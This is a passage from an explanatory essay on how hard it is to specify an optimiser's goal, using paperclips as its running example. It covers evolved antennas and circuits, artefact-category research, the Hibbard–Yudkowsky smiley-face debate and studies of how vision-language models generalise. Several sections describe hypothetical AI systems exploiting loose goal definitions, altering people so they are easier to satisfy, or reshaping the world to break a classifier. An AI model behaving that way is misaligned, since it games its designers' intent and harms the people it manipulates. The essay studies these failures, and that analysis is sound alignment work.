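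A safer version would count a clip only if it would have satisfied an office worker on the day the designers wrote the goal. Nothing the optimiser does to people afterwards can change which clips count. But this condition still depends on what the clip could do for someone, so it is a capacity function again, and the optimiser has to test clips on a model of an office worker.

### Searches scored on function

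Engineers have run real searches of this kind on a much smaller scale. An *evolutionary algorithm* keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one with a *fitness function*, and produces new candidates by varying and recombining the best. The fitness function can measure what a design does, regardless of its physical form.

Linden, Hornby and colleagues used this method to design an antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission with three satellites, each about half a metre across. The antenna had to send and receive well at angles between 40 and 80 degrees from straight up. It also had to reflect very little of the signal back into the transmitter, weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide. The engineers limited the search to wire antennas with four identical arms. Each candidate was a small program that built one arm by adding lengths of wire and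 turning in new directions. A simulator calculated the antenna's performance, and the fitness function combined the amount of reflection with the shortfall in signal strength, measured every five degrees.

The winning design met the requirements. The evolved antennas looked organic, with a structure the team thought expert designers would be unlikely to produce, and they worked better than the conventional design NASA had commissioned from a contractor. Each satellite carried two antennas. In tests on a model of the satellite, two conventional antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one of each type achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. This is a strong example of the benefit of specifying a goal by function, because nobody specifying the antenna by its shape would have asked for this design.

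*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, reports that the mission's requirements changed while the first evolved antennas were being tested for flight. The satellites would fly in a much lower orbit, so they also needed some signal between 0 and 40 degrees from straight up. An antenna with four identical arms sends no signal straight up because of its symmetry. The original fitness function did not measure that direction, so the design still scored as well as before, even though it was useless for the new orbit.

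The team switched to a single arm, changed the fitness function and had a new antenna within a month. They also banned branching wires, which had been hard to make precisely enough. This restriction on form made up for the fitness function not scoring how precisely a design could be made. They built the new antenna and measured it in a chamber that absorbed stray radio waves, and it flew in March 2006.

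A search for an electronic oscillator went differently. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve a circuit that produces a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second, using ten transistors and no capacitors. The candidates were real circuits, which a computer configured by opening and closing switches on a board. The fitness function was:

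fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here, a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency and k is a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies measured, so it equals 1 for a perfectly steady signal. The last bracket is largest when the frequency matches the target. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so Layzell rewarded strong output even when it was only noise, to give the search a starting point. The equipment took 20 samples over two milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles of the target signal.

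Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly but did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which the tracks of the circuit board picked up like an aerial. Those signals happened to be steady enough over two milliseconds to score well. The fitness function gave no credit for frequencies of 60 cycles per second or below, to exclude the hum of the British mains supply at 50, but nobody had anticipated the signals from the computers.

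Even circuits that did oscillate could depend on their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had failed without the oscilloscope Layzell was using to measure them. When the experimenters replaced the transistors in one typical oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%.

Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio because they were interested in how new senses evolve, and their search had built a sensor nobody had planned. They argue that a simulation could hardly have done this, because a simulated circuit can respond only to the influences a programmer has included. For someone who wants an oscillator, that limit is a reason to use a simulation. The antenna search could not exploit a nearby computer, because its simulator did not contain one. But a search can also exploit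 a simulator's errors, so it was important that the NASA team built and measured the antenna.

The radio passed because the test conditions C consisted of one room, one set of parts and two milliseconds. It would probably have failed with a longer sample, in another building or with different transistors. Broadening the test conditions is also the remedy when a search scores programs by whether they pass a set of software tests. But the designers have to think of each condition themselves, and they had not noticed that the laboratory computers were one.

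A functional goal is only as good as the conditions used to test the function. For a paperclip, the designers would have to specify the number of sheets, the kind of paper, the humidity, the roughness of the handling, and how many times the clip must come off and go back on. That list would be about as long as the physical description it was meant to replace.

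## Combining form, function and the maker's intention

In *The Function of Structures* (1986), Marvin Minsky thought that neither a list of parts nor a statement of use could capture what a chair is. Many chairs do not divide into legs, a back and a seat, and about all that chairs have in common is their intended use. But Minsky thinks that defining a chair as "something you can sit upon" makes it seem as insubstantial as a wish. The definition is also too broad, as Stark and Bowyer's program was when it accepted a waste bin as a chair.

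His solution is to link each part of the chair to the need of the human body that it serves. Someone who doesn't know these links might crawl under a chair instead of sitting on it. Knowing them also makes it possible to work out that a box will do as a chair, if it is the right height and the sitter doesn't need a backrest or room to bend the knees.

A paperclip's form and function are similarly linked. Its wire is springy, so the inner loop presses the sheets against the outer one. The loops have rounded ends, so paper slides in without tearing. A definition that lists the shape and the use separately leaves out these connections.

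### Artefacts as physical and intentional

Philosophers use the word *artefact* for an object that people make for a purpose. In *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, Kroes and Meijers (2002) start from two ways in which people think about the world, as physical objects that interact causally and as agents, mainly human beings, who represent the world and act in it intentionally. A technical artefact needs both descriptions because it is a physical structure with a function, and the function refers to what people want. Kroes's later book *Technical Artefacts* treats such objects as hybrids of physical and intentional features. For example, a record of the position of every atom in a paperclip would leave out what it is for, and someone who knew only that it was for holding paper couldn't tell whether it was wire or plastic.

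A definition might need two parts, and the "function+" account of the philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas is one proposal for joining them. As Ferrario (2025) describes it in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the account combines an artefact's function with other features, including its *operational principle*, which is roughly how its parts work together to perform the function. A paperclip and a staple both hold paper, but the clip does so by springing back against it and the staple by piercing it. A plastic clip can work on the same principle as a steel one. An optimiser's designers could therefore use the operational principle to exclude staples without excluding plastic clips, which they couldn't do with a definition by material.

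Other philosophers doubt that artefacts fall into well-defined kinds. One of their examples is a folded chair, which nobody can sit on until someone unfolds it. A definition that still counts it as a chair must refer either to its selected function or to a capacity that includes unfolding. The same choice arose with the straightened paperclip.

### How people sort artefacts

If people sorted artefacts by a single rule, the designers could try to write it down. Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested whether function provides such a rule. They used volunteers to establish the usual function and appearance of 12 common kinds of object, including boats, sweaters and couches. They then wrote descriptions that changed one and kept the other.

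In the first experiment, 40 people read about objects with the usual function but strange physical features. One object was made of rubber, with buckles across the back and sleeves that ended in gloves, and people wore it over a shirt for extra warmth. Participants rated whether it was a sweater from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), with 4 meaning "can't decide".

In the second experiment, 56 people read about objects that looked normal but might have a different function. One object was wedge-shaped, with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides. Malt and Johnson gave it either a "related" function as a prison for dangerous criminals, a "bizarre" function as a shelter and transport for marine animals, or a "denial" function as an automatic collector of sea life that no person could board.

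| Form | Function | Mean rating | Kinds rated above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | Usual | 4.35 | 7 of 12 |
| Usual | Related | 5.17 | 11 of 12 |
| Usual | Bizarre | 4.67 | 9 of 12 |
| Usual | Usual function impossible | 4.14 | 7 of 12 |

Objects with both the usual form and the usual function averaged more than 6.5 in each experiment. Malt and Johnson concluded that having the usual function is neither sufficient nor necessary for membership. The evidence against sufficiency is stronger. Participants tended to reject five of the 12 objects that had the right function, and the researchers suspected that several of the other seven had not looked odd enough. The case against necessity relies partly on an average of 4.14, which is barely above "can't decide". Still, a rating near the middle of the scale conflicts with a strict functional rule, which predicts that participants would clearly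 reject a boat that cannot carry people.

Malt and Johnson point out that defining a function more broadly than they did can make it cover other kinds of object. If a boat is for carrying anything over water, the animal transport qualifies, but so do rafts and life preservers. A couch that is simply "for people to sit on" has the same function as a stool. Broader categories are even harder to define by function. If a vehicle is something that moves people without much effort on their part, an escalator is a vehicle. Requiring wheels or an engine excludes the escalator, but it also excludes sleighs and brings form back into the definition.

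Other psychologists think the deciding factor is what the maker intended. Paul Bloom argued in 1996 that an object belongs to a kind if somebody successfully made it with the intention that it belong to the same kind as existing and earlier members. Kelemen and Carey (2007), in *The Essence of Artifacts*, defend a related view, in which the essence of an artefact is the function its designer originally intended. They cite several experiments with adults:

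- Lance Rips described an object that looked like an umbrella but whose creator had meant it to be a lampshade. People judged it a lampshade.
- In other studies, an object that someone had made for tea but that people used for watering flowers was still a teapot.
- People also said that a device was "for" exercising backs if somebody had designed it for that, even though its owners used it every day to stretch clothes.

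In *Artifacts and Original Intent*, Margolis and Laurence report a similar preference for the creator's intention over a different current use across the populations they compared, including university students in the UK. They caution that the method has limitations.

These results conflict with a later version of Malt and Johnson's study, published in 1992. It described a rubber sphere with a large suction cup, pulled by a team of dolphins, that was manufactured and sold to carry people over water for work or recreation. Participants did not accept it as a boat, even though they were told its intended function. Kelemen and Carey reply that participants probably didn't believe anyone would design a boat that way when better designs exist. People infer intentions from form and vice versa, so a strange enough form can make them doubt the description.

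People may well reason this way, but it makes the maker's intention a weaker rule for a machine. If an odd shape can override an explicit statement of the maker's purpose, someone who wants to reproduce people's judgements has to know which shapes are odd enough to do so.

Frank Keil's 1989 experiments examined how altering something affects what people think it is. If surgery makes another animal look and act exactly like a skunk, adults still say it is not a skunk. But when Keil's stories had someone turn a coffeepot into a bird feeder, people generally accepted that it had become a bird feeder. The coffeepot result fits an account based on form or current function, and also one based on the maker's intention if the person who altered the pot counts as a second maker.

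Children seem to rely more on shape. In a typical experiment described by Truxaw (2006), a child learns a name for a new object and then chooses between one with the same shape but a different function and one with the same function but a different shape. Several studies, including one by Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones in 1998, found that young children give the name to the object with the same shape. Some researchers concluded that function becomes central only at about age six. Kelemen and Carey object that many of these experiments used functions that had little to do with shape and were not very convincing as purposes. Gil Diesendruck and colleagues suggested in 2003 that children might attend to shape because a specific shape signals that somebody designed the object for a specific purpose.

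That would reconcile much of the evidence, since form, function and intention usually go together in objects that people make. A person who wants a mug to hold hot coffee closes the bottom and does not make it out of ice. Any of the three is therefore a good guide to the others, and people need no fixed ranking until they meet an object that has one without the others, as in a psychologist's experiment. An optimiser would also produce such objects wherever doing so saved material.

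Malt and Johnson suggest that membership might instead depend on *family resemblance*, a pattern of overlapping similarities with no feature common to every member. Guengoer (2023) argues for pluralism about artefact kinds, on the grounds that people's practices with artefacts vary and single-principle accounts face problems. If either view is right, no short rule will match the intended category exactly. The designers may not need an exact match, because leaving out acceptable paperclips usually does them little harm. They can avoid the disputed cases by accepting only objects with both the usual form and the usual function, the combination that participants rated above 6.5.

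However, participants gave those ratings to the objects they pictured, and the descriptions contained only three or four physical features and a function. No participant was likely to picture a wedge just large enough to float one person, with a sail the size of a postage stamp and a pebble on a thread for an anchor, but that object fits the description of the normal boat.

### Requiring form and function together

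Every added requirement removes objects from the specified category, so the easiest object to make that passes two tests is at least as hard to make as the easiest one that passes either test alone, but it can still be worthless.

Suppose the form clause requires solid steel wire, a hundred times as long as it is thick, bent into the loops of a Gem clip of any size. Suppose also that the function clause requires the clip to hold sheets of paper together when someone picks them up by one sheet.

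A clip is a spring. For a fixed shape and material, its stiffness is proportional to its size, and its grip is proportional to the stiffness multiplied by how far the paper forces it open. Suppose that a desk clip with 1 mm wire, on a stack of paper 1 mm thick, can support 50 grams of hanging paper. Then a clip s times that size, on a stack t millimetres thick, can support a weight of

W = 50 × s × t grams

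Ten sheets of office paper make a stack about 1 mm thick. When someone lifts one A4 sheet, the clip has to support the other nine, which weigh about 45 grams. Solving 45 = 50 × s × 1 gives s = 0.9, so the smallest clip that passes is nine-tenths the size of a desk clip. This is a good result because the form clause excludes staples and drops of water, and the function clause sets a sensible size without a measurement in millimetres.

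If the designers wrote only "two sheets of paper", the optimiser could choose a tissue 0.02 mm thick that weighs 2 grams per square metre, which is close to the finest Japanese tissue. An A4 sheet has an area of a sixteenth of a square metre, so it weighs 0.125 grams. The two sheets together are 0.04 mm thick, so 0.125 = 50 × s × 0.04, which gives s = 1/16. The clip is then less than 3 mm long and weighs about 0.15 milligrams.

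If the definition also leaves the size of the sheets open, the optimiser can use 5 mm squares of tissue that weigh 0.05 milligrams each. A clip a fiftieth of the normal size could support 40 milligrams, 800 times as much as it needs to. The optimiser could keep shrinking the clip until the wire would bend permanently when opened far enough to fit the tissue.

| Paper in the function clause | Size of clip | Number per tonne of steel |
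|---|---|---|
| Ten A4 sheets of office paper | 9/10 | 2.2 million |
| Two A4 sheets of the thinnest tissue | 1/16 | 6.6 billion |
| Two 5 mm scraps of that tissue | 1/50 or smaller | At least 200 billion |

Each of these clips has the right proportions and holds two or more sheets of paper. Requiring both is much better than specifying only proportions and alloy, which allowed about 10²⁶ chains of atoms per tonne. But the clips in the last two rows would be useless in an office, because the loose function clause lets the optimiser choose its own test. The form clause cannot correct this, because it doesn't specify a size either.

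An object can also meet the form and function clauses for unrelated reasons. If the designers forget to require solid wire, the optimiser could bend a desk-sized tube with a wall one atom thick into loops and coat it with glue. The tube would be shaped like a clip, but it would hold paper because of the glue rather than its shape.

Minsky's links and the operational principle both address this case. The designers would require the sheets to stay together *because* the loops press on them. A machine could test this by straightening the wire and trying again. If the sheets still stay together, the loops were not responsible. The designers would have to choose such tests carefully, since an object with glue that failed whenever the wire was straightened would pass this one. Still, requiring a connection between form and function excludes some objects that meet both requirements separately.

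### When the optimiser is the maker

The designers might add that a paperclip must be something its maker intended for holding paper, since no stationer would deliberately make a clip for scraps of tissue. But in the psychologists' experiments, a person's intention came with other things, such as ordinary materials and a wish for the object to work, which an optimiser's intention may lack.

The optimiser makes an object because it expects the object to raise its score. Whether it also intends the object to hold paper depends on whether holding paper helps the object count towards the score. If the function clause already requires the object to hold paper, the intention clause adds little. If nothing else requires it, the optimiser has to produce the intention separately, which may take few resources. It could build one small planning program with the goal of making things that hold paper,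 and give it poor information about what works. If that program then directed the manufacture of billions of useless specks, their immediate maker would have the required intention.

Bloom's account excludes the specks because their maker did not succeed. But the designers would then have to define success, and for a paperclip that means writing a functional test.

They could instead treat themselves as the makers and the optimiser as their tool, much as a manufacturer is the maker of what its machines produce. Read loosely, this means their intention applies to everything the machine produces, including the specks. A strict reading counts only the objects they had in mind, which gives the right answer but restates the intended category without giving the machine a way to recognise its members.

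A historical clause tries to avoid both problems by counting an object only if its maker made it the way people made paperclips before the system existed. History seems to matter to how people think about objects, and Gelman (2013) argues in *Artifacts and essentialism* that concepts of individual artefacts include this non-obvious feature. The clause also has a practical advantage, because the optimiser can't change how people made clips in the past and can at most falsify the records.

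The word "as" could refer to the makers' aims or to their methods. If it means their aims, the optimiser can again build a planner that has them. If it means their methods, the optimiser has to draw wire and bend it on machines like those in earlier factories. Those methods normally produced usable clips, but the same machines could make bad ones from thinner wire, so the designers would still have to specify which settings to copy. They would also have to decide whether human workers are part of the method. If so, people become an input to production, as satisfied users did under one of the functional definitions.

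The cut-off date prevents a different failure, in which the standard for clips drifts. Under Bloom's rule, a new clip has to belong with "existing and earlier" ones, which soon include the optimiser's own products. Suppose a machine applied the rule by accepting any clip at least nine-tenths the size of one it had already accepted. The optimiser could make each batch a tenth smaller than the last, and the forty-fourth batch would be less than a hundredth of the original size. Comparing every clip with those that people made before the cut-off date keeps the standard fixed.

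Defining a goal by what people made before a certain date also excludes anything invented later. This matters little for paperclips, because an office could manage with old designs indefinitely, but it would be serious for other goals. A system with the goal of making medicines as people made them before 1900 could never make penicillin. The designers could add new items to the standard, but the optimiser would then gain by influencing what they added.

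Even with a fixed date, the clause needs a rule for how far a new clip may differ from the old ones. A clip nine-tenths the size might be close enough, and so might one made of plastic instead of steel, but the date does not settle either case. The designers have many past examples of paperclips that people made and used, but they still have to decide how a machine should generalise from them.

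## Learning the category from examples

Designers who cannot define a paperclip can still recognise one. They could show a learning system many objects, each labelled as a paperclip or not, and let the system adjust itself until its answers match the labels. This method, called *supervised learning*, uses knowledge that people have but cannot put into words, and the designers do not have to decide beforehand whether form, function or history matters. A capable system might also learn features they would have forgotten to list, such as the solidity of the wire.

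### The galaxy of smiley faces

The longest-running dispute about this method concerns smiles. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) argued against controlling intelligent machines with laws, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes. He wanted machines to love all humans instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when people were unhappy.

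In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used this proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would also class a tiny picture of a smiley face as smiling. If so, a superintelligence that took its reward from the network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. He used the example again in his Stanford talk.

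Hibbard (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that molecular pictures would certainly not fool it. His 2004 design had already replaced the hard-wired version. In that design, one set of learning processes works out who is human and who is happy, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. Another learns how to act, and is rewarded when those people are happy. The recogniser therefore keeps learning as the world changes.

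Yudkowsky replied the next day that greater intelligence would not help, and referred to a story in the draft about the US Army. In the story, researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network also correctly sorted another 100 photographs that they had kept back, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky argued that a network the size of a galaxy could have learned the same thing from the same photographs. He never found an original source for the story, which may be invented.

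He expected the smile recogniser to go wrong in a similar way. A young AI cannot make molecular faces, so nobody shows it one labelled "not a smile". By the time it can make them, its programmers' frowns lower its score very little compared with what it gains from making a vast number of objects that it scores as smiles.

In his public response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard objected that this scenario contradicts itself, because Yudkowsky's machine is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a human face. He distinguished a failure of intelligence, such as the tank network's, from a failure of friendliness.

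Yudkowsky replied that it is easy to tell two things apart but hard to classify them. A computer can distinguish a photograph of a tank from one of an empty forest by comparing the pixels. To classify the photographs, it also needs information about which differences matter, and the pixels do not contain that information. If the army had wanted a detector of cloudy days, a slightly different learning algorithm might have learned to detect tanks instead from the same photographs and labels.

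Hibbard made his best argument three days later. He wrote that people agree about classifications well enough to understand each other, and that there is a very clear consensus that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to match the consensus if its reward for classifying things depends on agreeing with people.

That answers the charge that the machine would have to be stupid, but the machine now needs a test for whether people agree. Yudkowsky had already suggested that molecular loudspeakers chirping their approval might be the easiest way to pass such a test. If the test instead depends on the answers of real people, the machine gains by changing the people, which was also the trouble with counting only clips whose users are satisfied. Hibbard eventually accepted this second objection to his own plan, conceding in *The Error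 in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that a machine rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would alter them to be easier to satisfy. He still rejected the argument about smiley faces, but considered it moot after this admission.

### What the examples leave open

By then Yudkowsky had expanded his side of the correspondence into an essay, *Magical Categories* (2008). He imagines an AI whose training examples are three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. It becomes superintelligent and meets new objects, including a galaxy and two molecular smiley faces. It could group the molecular faces with the smiles or with the cats and boats, and either choice would agree with every label it has seen.

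A small black-and-white image, 256 pixels wide and 256 high, has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for dividing them into positive and negative. Any feasible set of examples still fits an enormous number of these rules. How a learner classifies a new case therefore depends on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour some rules over others that fit the examples equally well.

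Yudkowsky thinks the right answer seemed obvious to Hibbard because Hibbard knew what he wanted the machine to do. Whether a picture of a smile counts as a smile depends on why someone is asking. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is made of paint.

New technology can also raise questions that had no bearing on the old labels. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. A machine could not learn from labelled photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether ending hers would be murder. Nobody there was on life support, so the considerations that make her case hard would not have affected the labels.

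Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, agreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that happy faces were too shallow a goal. But he thought intelligence requires the ability to form deep, reliable abstractions, which are general concepts that capture what matters about many particular cases. In his view, a superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it couldn't tell smiling faces from happy people.

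Yudkowsky replied that Legg was still talking about differentiation. A superintelligence would know that a tiny smiley face is different from a human smile. It would also know that the smile of someone with a badly burned face is different from most smiles, but people would want the category to include that one. Recognising that a case is unusual therefore does not determine whether it belongs in the category.

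Deep abstractions do not determine the category either, because several of them fit the same example. An apple is a red thing, a biological product of evolution and an economic resource in the human market. A learner that had seen only apples labelled "yes" could accept tomatoes, inedible wild fruit or loaves of bread, depending on which abstraction it used. Yudkowsky added that Legg's point, if correct, counted against Hibbard's plan to reinforce behaviour with smiling faces, because a machine that never confused smiles with happiness would keep pursuing the smiles.

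A desk clip is made of bent wire, it grips paper, and somebody made it for gripping paper. Suppose that a learner considers only these three features (form, function and history), and that each is either present or absent. There are then eight kinds of object. The designers show the learner only two of these kinds, desk clips and coffee cups.

| Object | Form of a clip | Holds paper | Made to hold paper | Label |
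|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk clip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Paperclip |
| Coffee cup | No | No | No | Not a paperclip |
| Clip too weak to grip | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Plastic clamp | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Clip-shaped earring that grips paper | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Five-metre sculpture of a clip | Yes | No | No | None |
| Drop of water between two sheets | No | Yes | No | None |
| Clamp with a broken spring | No | No | Yes | None |

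A rule based only on form fits both labels, and so does one based only on function, only on history, or on any combination of the three. There are 2⁶, or 64, ways to fill in the six missing labels. For each unlabelled object, 32 of these include it in the category and 32 exclude it. More examples of desk clips and coffee cups would not eliminate any of the 64.

Odd objects are much more informative. Each one the designers label halves the number of remaining rules, so six labels would complete the table. But real objects differ in far more than three ways, and 30 yes-or-no features would produce about a billion kinds. The designers can label only the kinds they think of. They could add molecular smiley faces to the negative examples once somebody mentioned them, but they would also have to think of the very realistic tiny sculpture of a human face that Yudkowsky's essay mentions.

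In practice, no learner treats all 64 rules as equally likely. If a machine's inductive bias resembled a person's, a few examples might be enough, as they are for a child learning a word. Hibbard's argument from consensus relies on something like this resemblance. The arithmetic shows only that the examples alone don't determine the rule.

### A million paperclips

One proposal, from the LessWrong thread that also produced the recipe for bending wire, uses only positive examples. The designers collect a million paperclips from different manufacturers, and a program finds the 10,000 most similar to each other. An object counts as a paperclip if, on every dimension the program measures, it is closer to one of these clips than another clip in the set is.

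Suppose the program measures length, thickness, weight, alloy and stiffness. A chain of a hundred atoms fails on length alone. An exact copy of one of the 10,000 passes because its distance from the original is zero on every dimension. The optimiser would look for the lightest object that passes, but because weight is one of the dimensions, that object would be a good paperclip that weighs only a little less than the lightest clip in the set.

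The proposer was willing to let the machine invent strange dimensions. Adding dimensions cannot make a bad object pass, because each one is a further test, but it can exclude nearly all the good ones. Suppose a new clip from the same factories is compared with any two clips, A and B, from the set of 10,000. If all three vary at random, the new clip has an even chance of being closer to A than B is on any one dimension. On 50 independent dimensions, the chance of being closer on all of them is 1 in 2⁵⁰. There are about 100 million ways to choose A and B, so the new clip's chance of passing is at most 10⁸ / 2⁵⁰, or about one in 11 million. This would hardly matter to the designers, since the optimiser could still copy the 10,000 clips in the set.

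A missing dimension is more dangerous. If the program works from photographs taken from directly above, a life-size printed picture of a clip could match a real one on every dimension it measures. A picture measuring 33 by 8 mm on ordinary office paper weighs about 0.02 grams, so a tonne of paper would make about 47 million pictures, while a tonne of steel would make 1.6 million clips.

The designers cannot tell from a sample of factory-made clips whether they need to specify form, function or history, because the three go together in every clip. Whoever chooses the measurements therefore chooses the kind of definition. Measuring only shape and material produces a definition by form, adding a grip test brings in function, and adding production records brings in history. The program helps by supplying the tolerances, but someone has still made the choice that the designers had hoped to avoid.

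Another participant in the thread tested the method by imagining it applied to people. It would sample a million people from different continents, keep the 10,000 most alike, and judge everyone else by their similarity to those 10,000. The proposer did not object to this either, as long as nobody used it to show that someone was *not* a person.

The clustering proposal at least fixes its sample in advance. A system that kept regrouping whatever objects existed would have a further weakness, which the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates with birds. He imagines objects as points in a space, with similar objects close together. Robins and sparrows are at the centre of the bird cluster, penguins are near its edge, and Abraham Lincoln is very far away.

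Someone with enough power over the world could rearrange the clusters by filling the gaps between them. Armstrong invents "panguens", a range of animals that waddle on land, swim well and live in cold places. Most are mammals, some lay eggs, and all can interbreed with penguins. Penguins would then fit more naturally among the panguens than among the birds, although no penguin had changed. Grouping Lincoln with birds takes more work. It requires creating many hybrids of birds and humans, then hybrids of lizards with every mammal except humans, which pulls the other mammals away from humans. Lincoln then belongs to a natural cluster of bird-humans.

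For paperclips, this could take very few objects. Suppose a program separates clips from specks at the widest gap in the sizes of existing objects, and that the smallest clip is 20 mm long and the largest speck is 1 mm. If the optimiser makes 28 clips, each a tenth shorter than the last, they fill the gap. The program then has to draw its boundary elsewhere, possibly below the specks.

Armstrong concludes more generally that a powerful AI could make a definition useless even if it had worked well on everything in the world before. "Featherless biped" separates humans quite well from the other things that exist, and "smiling, with high levels of certain hormones" picks out happy humans fairly well. But both definitions wrongly include a toy robot with a painted smile and some hormones around its processor, which a powerful AI could build. He prefers to start with the actual set of humans and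 have the AI extend it as people would, cautiously where the usual human features don't occur together.

One commenter suggested that ancestry is harder to manipulate. Penguins are birds because they descend from birds, and no one can change the past. But an AI meant to create more happy humans must be allowed some influence over which humans exist. If the rule requires only that a human owe its existence in some way to earlier humans, molecular smiley faces could qualify, because their shape comes from human faces.

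### Knowing a concept and pursuing it

Machine learning improved greatly after the exchange between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, and some writers concluded that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in 2022 that learned concepts need not leave out anything important. Nobody can write a complete description of a human face, but programs trained on photographs produce convincing new faces that almost never lack a nose. Human values might be learnable in the same way.

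The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a related argument in 2023. GPT-4 could already judge ordinary outcomes about as sensibly as a person, he said, so designers had something close to a working function for telling good outcomes from bad, which people worried about AI had expected to be very hard to obtain. A current model can likewise easily explain that a customer who ordered paperclips would not be satisfied with a billion microscopic specks.

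The usual reply is that knowing a concept differs from having it as a goal. An optimiser might accurately model what its designers mean by "paperclip", because this helps it predict their behaviour, but still get its score from a faulty classifier. It could foresee that the specks would dismay its designers and still produce them. Yudkowsky argues that getting something into an AI's predictions is a different task from getting it into the AI's preferences.

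People who followed the early debate disagree about whether this was always the argument. Some remember hearing for years that an AI would know human values and not care, while others remember real doubt about whether it would learn them before it became dangerous. Both memories have some support. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that a superintelligence could tell the faces apart, and that it would not examine its own code and hand it back if the code did the wrong thing. But *Magical Categories* also describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories, and says people underestimate how hard their concepts are to learn from examples. Modern models are good evidence against that part of his case.

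The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. Below the essay, one commenter worried about an AI that could design better AIs but couldn't understand human values. Its successors would understand them, but by then they might have a different goal and no reason to change it. Another commenter suggested letting the goal improve along with the machine's understanding. The first objection was that a machine free to revise what "happy" means could redefine it as a counter that always goes up. As it turned out, language models could discuss human values fluently before they could do much AI research, so designers have been able to use that understanding while building more capable systems.

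They could use it by taking the score from a model that has learned the concept. The optimiser would propose an object, and the score would depend on whether the model classified it as a paperclip in the ordinary sense. This naturally extends Barnett's argument and avoids the reply about preferences, since the optimiser no longer has to care about the concept itself. But the model's classifications would have to stay accurate on whatever objects the optimiser finds, which is much more than Grace's example shows. A program that generates faces produces typical ones, whereas an optimiser would look for the object that a face classifier scores highest, and such searches can produce very strange images.

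### Tests on unfamiliar objects

Experiments can show how models extend a new category when the examples fit more than one rule. In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini that accept both pictures and text. In one task, they gave a nonsense name to three objects with the same shape and colour, then asked about objects that matched only in shape or only in colour. In another, a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and the model had to name a yellow cube. The examples in both tasks are consistent with naming by shape or by colour, so the model's answers show which it favours.

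Overall, the models gave more weight to shape than to colour, as people do, but how much more depended on how the researchers presented the objects. In both naming tasks, the preference for shape was stronger with photographs than with written descriptions. Models also gave more weight to colour when the description mentioned it first, so a designer who described the same examples in a different order might get a different category. In the written version of the task with three matching examples, GPT and Claude did not extend the name to either kind of partial match. This behaviour is safer in a system that supplies an optimiser's goal, because its errors are false negatives.

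A larger study, *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, June 2026), found errors in the other direction. The researchers built a set of 19,176 images from 90 concepts: 30 familiar things such as a chair, 30 combinations such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 inventions that resembled nothing real. They used image generators to alter each one in 11 ways, including deforming its shape, adding or removing parts, and changing its texture, colour or background. They applied each change up to 20 times, moving the object further from the original at every step.

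They then tested five models: GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller ones with open weights. Each model was shown an object with a made-up name, then an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Thirty people did the same task on 800 pairs of images, with three people rating each pair.

The same changes largely affected the models' ratings and people's ratings. Both fell most when an object gained or lost parts or changed shape, and much less when its colour changed. But after ten rounds of removing parts or deforming the shape, the average human rating was below 3, which meant that people rejected the name, while most models' ratings were still between 4, the neutral point, and 6. By the last step, people also rated the invented objects two points lower than the familiar ones, while the models rated the two groups about the same.

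One possible explanation was that the models tended to agree. To check, Tür and colleagues gave one of the smaller models, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of completely different objects, which they expected any person to rate 1 or 2. The model's most common answer was 3, and in 30% of cases it answered 6, agreeing that two unrelated objects could have the same name.

An optimiser scored by Qwen2-VL's answers would have many false positives to choose from. But the results may exaggerate the problem for a system built today. The models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and they learned each name from a single picture, while the designers of a paperclip goal could supply thousands. Some of the images were also faulty. The researchers checked 100 of the more elaborate alterations by hand and found that 18 were noisy or otherwise undesirable.

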